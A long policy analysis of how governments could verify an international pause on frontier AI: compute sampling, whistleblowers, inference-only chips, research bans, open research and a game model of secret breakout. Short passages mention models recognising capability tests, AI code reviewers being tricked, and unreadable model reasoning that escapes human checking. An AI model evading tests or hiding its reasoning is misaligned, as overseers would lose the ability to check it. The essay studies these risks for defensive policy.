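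Inspectors need more samples to enforce the same compute cap at a larger site. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 1 percent of the work is what 100 chips can do, and they would need nearly eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP. In one with 100,000, 1 percent is the work of 1,000 chips, which would get there in just over three weeks. Inspectors at the larger site therefore have to be able to detect a violation that makes up a tenth as much of the site's work, which takes ten times as many samples.

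Inspectors should also sample jobs in proportion to the computing time they use. Otherwise a huge training run could count as one job among millions of short conversations, and inspectors would almost never pick it.

The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a violation and never flags honest work. If reruns expose only half of the violations they check, inspectors need about twice as many samples. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one honest job in a thousand fails its rerun because of a technical fault, an inspector who draws 3,000 samples from a fully compliant data centre has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the same as if 0.1 percent of the work had been in violation. The fault rate has to be far below the violation rate that inspectors hope to detect, or inspectors need a quick way to tell faults from violations.

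Cankaya considers this a problem for the whole agreement, because a cheater could blame a malfunction and an overcautious inspector could treat every malfunction as cheating. The draft calls for tests beforehand to learn which faults are common, and for an agreed procedure for determining whether each failure was an error or intentional.

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Cankaya's rule is that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 63 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to be more than about 1.6 times the gain. That is hard to achieve if the gain is superintelligence and the country expects to win with it.

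Rerunning samples also can't detect computing that was never logged. In an online discussion titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objected that Cankaya's design would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres that inspectors didn't know about. The reply agreed that this was a very important problem, but called it more political than technical and left it outside the design. The sampling calculation therefore depends on an accurate chip count beforehand.

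### What staff can reveal

People who work on AI can reveal things that equipment cannot detect, such as whether their employer has another data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees parts of their employer's declarations and giving them regular private contact with inspectors. Rewards and anonymity could encourage them to report anything false. Inspectors could also find contradictions in interviews, even when nobody means to reveal a violation. The countries would agree on the interview topics in advance to protect other secrets.

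The sampling formula shows roughly why large projects are harder to keep secret. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent when 200 people know and 18 percent when 20 do. The real chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so these figures are probably too high for a determined state.

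This evidence could also weaken as AI improves. If AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people need to know what a data centre is doing, though some would still have to run the organisation and maintain the buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries could require AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that nobody had removed the requirement.

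National intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. But an agency may be unwilling to explain how it knows something, which makes it harder to convince other countries.

### How inference-only hardware changes the task

Most of the difficulty so far comes from chips that can do both training and inference. If a chip can only run finished models, inspectors have to confirm that it has the approved design and that nobody has modified it, and they can do much of this at the factory. They don't have to examine each job to rule out training. The hardwired pause relies on such chips, though older chips would still need the full set of checks.

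Inspectors could get part of the benefit from existing chips by restricting the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the larger updates that chips exchange while training a model together.

Training a model across many groups of chips requires each group to send out far more data than answering users does, as in this example with invented but plausible numbers. If a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, its answers take up 0.4 megabytes a second. Inspectors might allow a hundred times that, or 40 megabytes a second. To train a model with a trillion weights in the usual way, each group would have to send about two terabytes for every update. At 40 megabytes a second, one update would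 take 14 hours, and 10,000 updates would take 16 years.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could set this up with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. They would have to review the permitted link speed regularly, because better distributed training methods can work with slower links. The limit also doesn't stop 128 chips from training a smaller model on their own. At half their peak computing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so a treaty with a low compute cap would need smaller groups or additional checks.

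Checks on inference are also likely to be ready sooner than checks on training. Cankaya's taps can surround a few hundred chips that serve customers, because little of the important traffic leaves the group. To monitor training, the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or copy data from much faster internal links. A participant in the discussion *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* suggests checking inference first, and auditing finished models until training checks are ready.

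That order suits a pause better than it suits most other agreements. If all new frontier training is illegal, inspectors only need to confirm that the chips were doing permitted inference, not that a training run followed detailed rules. Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference less clear, because a model being trained this way produces many answers, and producing them is inference. Cankaya lists as an open question how much hidden inference and reinforcement learning would matter.

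### How close the technology is

Published estimates of when verification will be ready differ by several years. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that the plan allows one to two years to develop verification that works without trust. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. The United Nations brief, however, lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things governments could verify now or in the near future.

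Some of the disagreement is about what inspectors would have to prove. Harack and colleagues deliberately set demanding conditions. They assume small, scattered data centres and rapid improvement in algorithms, and they want a system that could cover secret military work without revealing it. A pause with no exemption for armed forces would also need such a system. Scher and Thiergart want methods that would work against a well-resourced state. They doubt that measurements such as power use could reliably distinguish training from inference against such an opponent, but think temporary access to the code might make this feasible.

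The strictest rules are the easiest to check. To confirm that a data centre was switched off, inspectors could use guards and a power meter, which is decades-old technology. They would need better tools to confirm that it was running only inference, and better ones still to confirm that a training run had used only approved methods. Governments could begin with a complete shutdown and allow more as the tools improved, but the shutdown would be crude and expensive, and it would also switch off the AI products people already use.

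Scher and Thiergart similarly think countries could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors inside a data centre can often do the work of equipment that doesn't exist yet. An early pause therefore depends more on whether states will admit inspectors than on whether engineers finish that equipment.

The technical methods are still mostly designs. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expected that a determined state could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers had made substantial progress. Cankaya wants a system that countries could install in weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. The draft leaves basic questions open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

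The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested one small part of such a system. Its method checks that a computer's memory contains only numbers chosen for the test, leaving no room for an undeclared model. As samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*, inspectors send a starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply.

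The machine can answer in time only if it has kept the numbers in memory. In Amodo's tests, recomputing a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps, and the main processor could do only about 40,900 in a millisecond. The check shows what was in memory at that moment, but not what the machine did beforehand.

Amodo ran the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its roughly 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. From speed tests on Nvidia's H200 chips, the firm estimates that one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if inspectors also wanted its disks wiped. The firm corrected the times it first published, which had left out part of the security requirement. The experiment shows that the idea works on a small machine, but a data centre has thousands of trays, and nobody was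 trying to defeat the test.

Verification work is also short of money and people. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of monitoring hardware, and $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for related work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* appeals for founders, diplomats and funders as well as engineers, partly because nobody has yet prepared the supply chains to produce the equipment in quantity.

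For verification to be ready for Plan A's 2029 deal, serious work has to begin by 2027 if development takes two years, and should have begun in 2024 if it takes five. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures. Joint preparation could save time later, because officials in either country are unlikely to accept monitoring equipment that only the other country's engineers have tested.

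## Verifying that forbidden research has stopped

Even if inspectors could account for every large group of chips, AI could keep improving, because better algorithms let smaller clusters do the same work. A lasting pause may therefore need to ban some research, as the MIRI treaty does.

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on the number of chips. A new training method may be a page of mathematics that a researcher can memorise and take across a border. It might improve both a permitted medical model and a forbidden general one, so even an inspector who has read it may not know whether it breaks the rules.

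### How much computing a new idea needs

Chip inspectors could miss much of the forbidden research, because many new ideas don't need huge experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in pre-training two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute that the inventors of each one reported. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with the compute that trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

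Under the MIRI treaty, anyone may own up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so research that needs little compute could continue undetected. The experiments behind the transformer, an advance equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. One H100 running at half its peak speed could repeat them all in under a day.

Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, so each discovery took more resources than he counted. But researchers working under a cap could also have used fewer. He covers only pre-training methods that open developers disclosed.

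Among innovations that took significant computing, the amount used for each also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which is the MIRI treaty's limit for any new training run.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives another reason why small clusters may not be enough. Engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and a 2025 study found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with scale. A secret team could therefore collect promising ideas with little computing power but would have trouble telling which ones matter at scale. It is unclear how much this would slow the team, because nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits frontier research.

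### What counts as forbidden, and who would be watched

Scher deliberately leaves open which research a pause should ban and asks only how governments could check that a ban is being followed. The MIRI treaty, which Scher co-authored, divides restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. A technical office would decide which research belongs in each category and could revise those decisions. The treaty would also forbid governments to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, and would let the office extend the rules to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

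Scher has three kinds of violator in mind:

- a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centre
- a known developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that mostly obeys the law
- a rogue academic or small group, likely to make slow progress unless it finds a new approach

Known developers could continue serving their existing models, but inspectors would still watch them closely. These developers have the staff and equipment to do forbidden research, and their permitted work looks much like it.

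The number of people to watch depends on how much skill the forbidden work takes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, but the head of an Amazon research lab said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues settle on tens of thousands, which an agency could plausibly track.

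A ban would also deter many people from doing the research. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a year's worth of improvement would take ten to a hundred years. But the remaining effort would probably include secret state projects, which have the most money and are the least likely to be stopped by their own police.

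### What inspectors could learn

Scher lists 28 methods, five of which help prevent violations rather than detect them. These are some of the main ones not covered in the earlier discussion of chips and staff.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the code for monitored training runs | Whether a run uses an algorithm nobody has declared | It covers only monitored chips |
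| AI review of a developer's code and experiment logs | Signs of forbidden experiments | Inspectors must know that the reviewer saw everything and that nobody tricked it |
| Full-time auditors | What a declared organisation's staff work on | They cannot see work done elsewhere |
| Research plans registered in advance | Whether a project is likely to break the rules | It is hard to predict where research will lead |
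| Statements signed by several employees | That people have accepted legal responsibility for a claim | A disciplined state can get false signatures |
| Search warrants | Notes, files and records of experiments | Inspectors need a suspect first |
| Tests for unexplained gains in a model's ability | That somebody may have improved the methods | Models can recognise tests, and a secret project won't submit its model |
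| Lie detectors | A reason to investigate further | Scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. He suggests copying the reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Scher and colleagues warn that a government may see rewards as payments to its citizens for betraying it.

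For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review, which could keep trade secrets from human inspectors unless it found something suspicious. He also singles out the review of training code, which can work even if inspectors never find the research itself. If a secret team discovers a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, it still needs a large cluster to get the full benefit, and under a working chip agreement all large clusters are monitored. If inspectors find an unknown algorithm in a training run on one of them, they have evidence that somebody did forbidden research. The check fails if the algorithm is so efficient that the team can get what it needs from the hidden cluster.

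### When AI does the research

AI companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI can do the experts' work. Interviews, employment records and rewards for informants will then be much less useful.

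Inspectors could monitor AI models instead of researchers, using software to scan what people ask the models, and what the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. This raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But users can disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that the scan would have to cover nearly all chips to give much confidence that the research had stopped.

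Governments could also try to keep AI from becoming good at AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would cap computer code at 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. He concedes that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The rule would also come too late for capable models that already exist, and a determined state might steal their weights.

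Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since they could both run the experiments and house the AI researchers. He is unsure how easy research restrictions would be to verify and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. His uncertainty seems right, since nobody has tried the listed methods for this purpose. A research ban also does not make up for a poor chip count, because its best check on a secret discovery depends on that count.

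### Doing the research in the open

Plan A would instead keep frontier research public, so that no company or country gains a secret lead from work in the declared laboratories. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo called this "total research transparency" and listed it as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes a system in which companies do all their training and experiments in special research data centres, where American and Chinese monitors make sure they log everything. Anyone may buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning are open to inspection, but the weights and some of the data are not. Ordinary users access the finished models through separate data centres that only do inference.

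To protect the weights, the research centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A thief using the whole connection could still take out a one-terabyte model in 12 days, so the limit works only together with the plan's other protection, publishing a copy of everything that leaves. If that forced the thief to hide the stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic, the theft would take more than three years.

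Openness would make the rules easier to write as well as enforce. Outsiders now investigate AI companies under restrictions. According to a METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss what the companies had told them. If the research were public, outside scientists could look for dangers they had not thought to ask about, and rival companies could point out violations as they happened.

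Research transparency would also weaken the incentive to explore methods that make a model's reasoning unreadable. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable English so that people can check it, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable methods in case a competitor develops them first. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that this reason disappears if competitors would see and copy any such method at once. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* thought this overstated, because the first company to use a method still gains something before the others catch up. How much it gains depends on how quickly the others can put a published method to use.

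The main drawback of openness is that secret projects and countries outside the agreement can read the research too. In Gan's terms, openness increases diffusion to followers who have promised nothing in return. The supplement gives rough guesses for the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under three arrangements. In the middle one, "filtered transparency", auditors publish edited reports and researchers can come and go. In the strictest, researchers live on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside.

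These guesses give a simple estimate of how much a secret project would gain. If algorithms improve r-fold a year and a share f of that progress leaks, after t years the project's chips can do work that would have needed r^(ft) times as many chips at the start. This assumes that the project discovers nothing itself and that the methods that leak are as useful as the ones that don't.

| Arrangement | Share leaked | Gain after five years if algorithms improve threefold a year | Gain if they improve 1.5-fold a year |
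|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 40 times | 3.9 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13 times | 2.6 times |
| Researchers confined on site | 14% | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |

Total transparency helps a secret project about three times as much as filtered transparency when progress is fast, but only 1.5 times as much when it is slow. The supplement therefore relies more on slowing the discovery of new algorithms than on keeping them secret. It still recommends total transparency because the AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone who thought a hidden data centre was the bigger danger would choose differently given the same numbers.

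The scenario tests this choice when researchers come close to a method that would let AI keep learning on the job from little data, and companies and nonprofits all over the world notice at once. The AI Futures Project concedes that the method would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. Such a project could use the method while the public is still debating whether to ban it.

Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* worried that somebody might use a published technique to upgrade models that people have already downloaded, which no government can recall. They also argued that because publication is irreversible, it calls for caution when experts disagree about whether openness or secrecy is safer. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden breakthroughs in model design that work with little computing power have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring, but the transformer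 was one such breakthrough.

Transparency also has powerful opponents. The METR employee writing at Planned Obsolescence accepts that it would destroy nearly all of the companies' intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China, and expects a weaker system of outside auditors instead. Transparency suits a slowdown better than a full pause, because a ban on frontier research leaves little to publish and inspectors must again search for hidden work.

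### Scientific freedom, surveillance and false accusations

A research ban would punish people for pursuing ideas that might turn out to be harmless. Scher and colleagues mainly reply that unrestricted research would eventually be worse for freedom. If the amount of computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, governments would one day have to monitor home computers, which the group considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also want to keep the ban narrow by exempting work on particular applications.

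The officials who draw the line would determine how narrow the ban stayed. They would have to judge projects before anyone knew the results, and a cautious official might refuse anything doubtful. Scientists have drawn such lines themselves before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists working on recombinant DNA agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments. AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists did, so voluntary restraint alone would probably fail.

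The surveillance could be severe. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices that ban personal phones, and undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is a good reason to start with them.

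Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade those who don't, since they would get the surveillance and see no benefit. Plan A raises a similar worry, that the American and Chinese governments might begin with its rules and drift into something more authoritarian. The AI Futures Project replies that rival plans share this risk, and that Plan A at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see more.

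False accusations are a problem for any screening system when violators are rare. Suppose 20 of 20,000 monitored researchers are breaking the ban, and a lie-detector interview catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The interview would flag 16 guilty people and 999 innocent ones, so a flagged researcher would have less than a 2 percent chance of being guilty. A second, independent check of those flagged, with the same error rates, would leave about 13 guilty people and 50 innocent ones.

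A failed test can therefore justify further investigation but not punishment, which is how Scher treats lie detectors. Some of his other suggestions would also protect the innocent. An international judge could approve search warrants, and a researcher's own government could sit in on interviews. Researchers who had registered their plans and received approval could point to that if accused later. The treaty would also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of something forbidden, which should help the people who make them, provided they trust the office that receives the reports.

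### When officials explain the evidence away

Even good evidence has no effect until somebody acts on it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay from a project called Algorism whose author drafted it with several AI systems, makes this its central criticism. An official has to decide whether missing computing time is a bookkeeping error or part of a secret project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound or wishful. According to the essay, the monitoring works in Plan A's disaster scenarios, and the disasters happen because regulators defer to companies or a leader convinces himself that he should race ahead.

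Incentives don't fully solve this. A treaty can remove the incentive to cheat deliberately, but that doesn't deter an official who honestly misreads an ambiguous result and so doesn't think anyone is cheating. The essay's remedy is a code of conduct for everyone involved, including presidents and chief executives, that starts with telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing harm. This remedy is weaker than the essay's diagnosis. Rivals want verification because they don't trust each other's promises, and a promise to be honest is no easier to check than a promise to pause.

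Giving the evidence to people who have no reason to explain it away would help more. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers this kind of concern by saying that all the evidence behind a decision to ban a training method would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. The MIRI treaty would keep more secret, but it would share everything its inspectors learn with both the US and Chinese governments, and each has a strong motive to notice the other's violations.

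The same treaty's short-notice inspections of suspicious sites require consensus in the Executive Council, on which the United States and China both sit, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no such veto, although no country has ever requested a short-notice inspection under it.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that reliable lie detection, if anyone invents it, would make agreements much more stable, because leaders who refused the test would have to explain why. The test would catch a leader who was hiding a secret laboratory, but not one who sincerely believed that the warning signs meant nothing.

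## Detecting and answering a secret breakout

Each party to a verified pause stops because it expects the others to stop too. If one secretly resumes forbidden development, which is called a breakout, the rest are in the same position as a developer that paused alone. If the breakout gets far enough before anyone responds, the pause ends with a rival winning.

Inspectors therefore have to find a breakout early as well as reliably. The response window is the time the other parties have to find and answer a breakout before it succeeds. Its length depends mostly on how much computing power the cheating party can use and how far behind that party starts.

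### How large a hidden project could be

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and governments would trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips.

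The estimate is a forecast, and the quality of those records limits its accuracy. The records will be least reliable for chips that buyers have resold or smuggled, which are also the chips that anyone cheating would most want.

The scenario assumes the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Those 500,000 would be 1.5 percent of a national stock of 33 million, so the two estimates are consistent if the cheating country owns about a sixth of the world's computing power.

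Half a million H100s is a lot by today's standards. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of them in five months, the hidden project could repeat the run in one month. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 350 megawatts, though newer chips could do the same work with less power. The cheater would probably have to spread them over many sites.

The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would still be slow, because about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise be doing AI research. That is 200 times the hidden project's computing power. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would move at about 7 percent of the pace those chips could sustain. Ten years of hidden work would then equal about eight and a half months of open work. This rough check ignores any methods that leak to the project, but it fits the AI Futures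 Project's calculation, as Alexander reports it, that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

In the scenario, inspectors also get better tools over time. By 2040 they are very confident that no hidden project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors, which nobody has yet invented. Even without lie detectors, the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, but it is less sure.

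### Would a government try it?

A hidden project wins only if it escapes detection and progresses fast enough. The scenario puts the chance of that below 10 percent and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader who quotes this passage on the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, arguing that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China could come out ahead by signing the deal and running a hidden project even if the project never succeeded.

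The objection exposes a weakness in the 10 percent argument. The estimate combines projects that inspectors catch with projects that are merely too slow, and if nobody finds a slow project, its owner loses very little. A small chance of success is therefore not enough to deter a government unless it also expects a good chance of getting caught and a serious loss if that happens.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, expects China to cheat. It argues that the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. It adds that because China is behind in AI models and hardware, China gains by slowing everyone else while trying to speed up.

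This is a strong argument against a treaty that each country enforces on its own companies. Plan A already assumes that China will hide as many chips as it can, so it puts foreign auditors in the factories and data centres. To defeat the plan, critics would have to show that China could hide much more than 1.5 percent.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter thought neither government would attempt a hidden project, because both would be afraid of AI by the time they agreed to a deal this drastic. The commenter also put the chance that spies would uncover such a project above 70 percent. Another participant replied that fear doesn't remove the temptation, because governments that consider AI very dangerous will set a lower limit on it, and each will still gain an advantage by secretly going somewhat above that limit.

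### Gan's agreement game

Gan models this temptation as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. Each can keep its promise or secretly advance, so each country has four possible payoffs.

| Payoff | What happens | Value in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| T (breakout) | The country advances, and its rival does not respond in time. | 3.2 |
| C (cooperation) | Both countries pause. | 2.5 |
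| R (race) | Both countries advance. | 1.0 |
| S (waiting) | The country keeps pausing while its rival advances. | 0.6 |

To get these values, Gan supposes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if nobody advances, 20 percent if one country does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs for cooperation, breakout and a race are then

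C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing yields 3.2 and pausing yields 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 and pausing yields 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer a mutual pause, which would give them 2.5 each.

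Monitoring can change this. Suppose that while a breakout is under way, inspectors discover it at an average rate of m findings per month, at random times. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). In that case the cheat gets T. If they do find something, the rival restarts its own development and the cheat gets R. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

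C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R

Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by T − R gives

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R)

Taking logarithms gives the monitoring rate needed to deter a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The required monitoring rate is inversely proportional to the window, so inspectors with half the time must monitor at twice the rate.

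The countries must also be willing to pay. If each unit of monitoring costs each country η, a country that cooperates ends up with C − ηm. It will accept the agreement only if this is at least R, the payoff from racing, so the most it will pay for is

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27. The limit is then 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month, which means an average wait of 18 months for a finding. Both conditions can hold only if the window is long enough:

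w ≥ ηξ/(C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months

With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by cooperating.

### A breakout that usually succeeds

The response window in Gan's example is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires only 0.0319 detections a month. At that rate, inspectors have a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. This is enough because a cheat who is caught gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 from cooperating, and the risk of that loss just offsets the possible gain from cheating.

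The other 68 percent of attempts would succeed. Gan's monitoring deters a government that accepts the payoffs used in the game and believes the inspectors' odds of catching it. A president who cared more about control, or who thought the inspectors incompetent, might try anyway.

To keep the success rate at or below β, m must be at least ln(1/β)/w. For a 10 percent success rate and a 12-month window, that is 0.192 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence needs. This monitoring would cost each country 5.2, while cooperation gains it only 1.5. If the countries did as much monitoring as that gain justifies, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51 percent of the time. For the monitoring needed to reach 10 percent to be worthwhile, its unit cost would have to fall from 27 to less than 8.

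### Why the window shrinks

If the follower breaks out, the leader has to restart before the follower catches up. Gan measures the response window as the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in carrying out the response.

Catch-up time falls during the pause even if everyone complies. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's calibration, the number of chips doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks out after two years has the same gap to close as on the first day but 16 times as many chips. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research runs four times as fast. Diffusion from the leader doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters.

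| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would find the monitoring worth the cost.

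A detection standard that is fast enough at the start of a pause can also become too slow later, even if it stays the same. Suppose inspectors are sure to find any breakout within ten months. If the breakout began on the first day of the pause, the leader would have at least two months to respond before the follower caught up. If it began a year later, the follower would catch up in 8.61 months, more than a month before detection is guaranteed.

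### What moves the date

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, so a limit of 18.9 months would be a serious problem for it. But that limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
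| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81 percent | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |

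Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and the 31.8-month mark for cheaper monitoring comes near the end of it. After that, a breakout would take longer than the time left in the pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up.

Monitoring may cost less than Gan assumes. In his example, it uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation on the first day. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo expects the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. That is tiny compared with what both governments would have at stake. But inspections also expose some of a country's secrets. Gan's model leaves out this harm, which may matter more to a government than money.

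Matched safety research makes keeping the agreement more valuable. Gan supposes that the treaty commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and that the follower returns to its own weaker programme if the agreement fails. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. The window they need falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The commitment would be worth having even if checking it raised the cost of monitoring by a quarter.

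Nearly equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research benefits more from every new chip. One with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, however, the two countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, making an agreement possible.

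If two countries are at the same level, one that cheats is ahead from its first day. Whether an agreement can start, and how long it lasts, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of progress at full speed is enough, no agreement can start with monitoring at its baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

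Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up before the pause in 2035. This makes the agreement fairer and prevents any one country from dominating, but it also removes the head start that would have given the leader time to react to a secret breakout.

### How far to trust the result

As Gan acknowledges, no evidence supports the payoffs in the game. They illustrate how the parts fit together, and 18.9 months is not a prediction about any real treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is much better supported than the date. The window shrank in every variation Gan tried in which one existed, and doubling the length of the race to 36 months moved the date by only 0.2 months.

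The game also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the level where the leader stopped. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waits 36 months can still finish first, so the game's result applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

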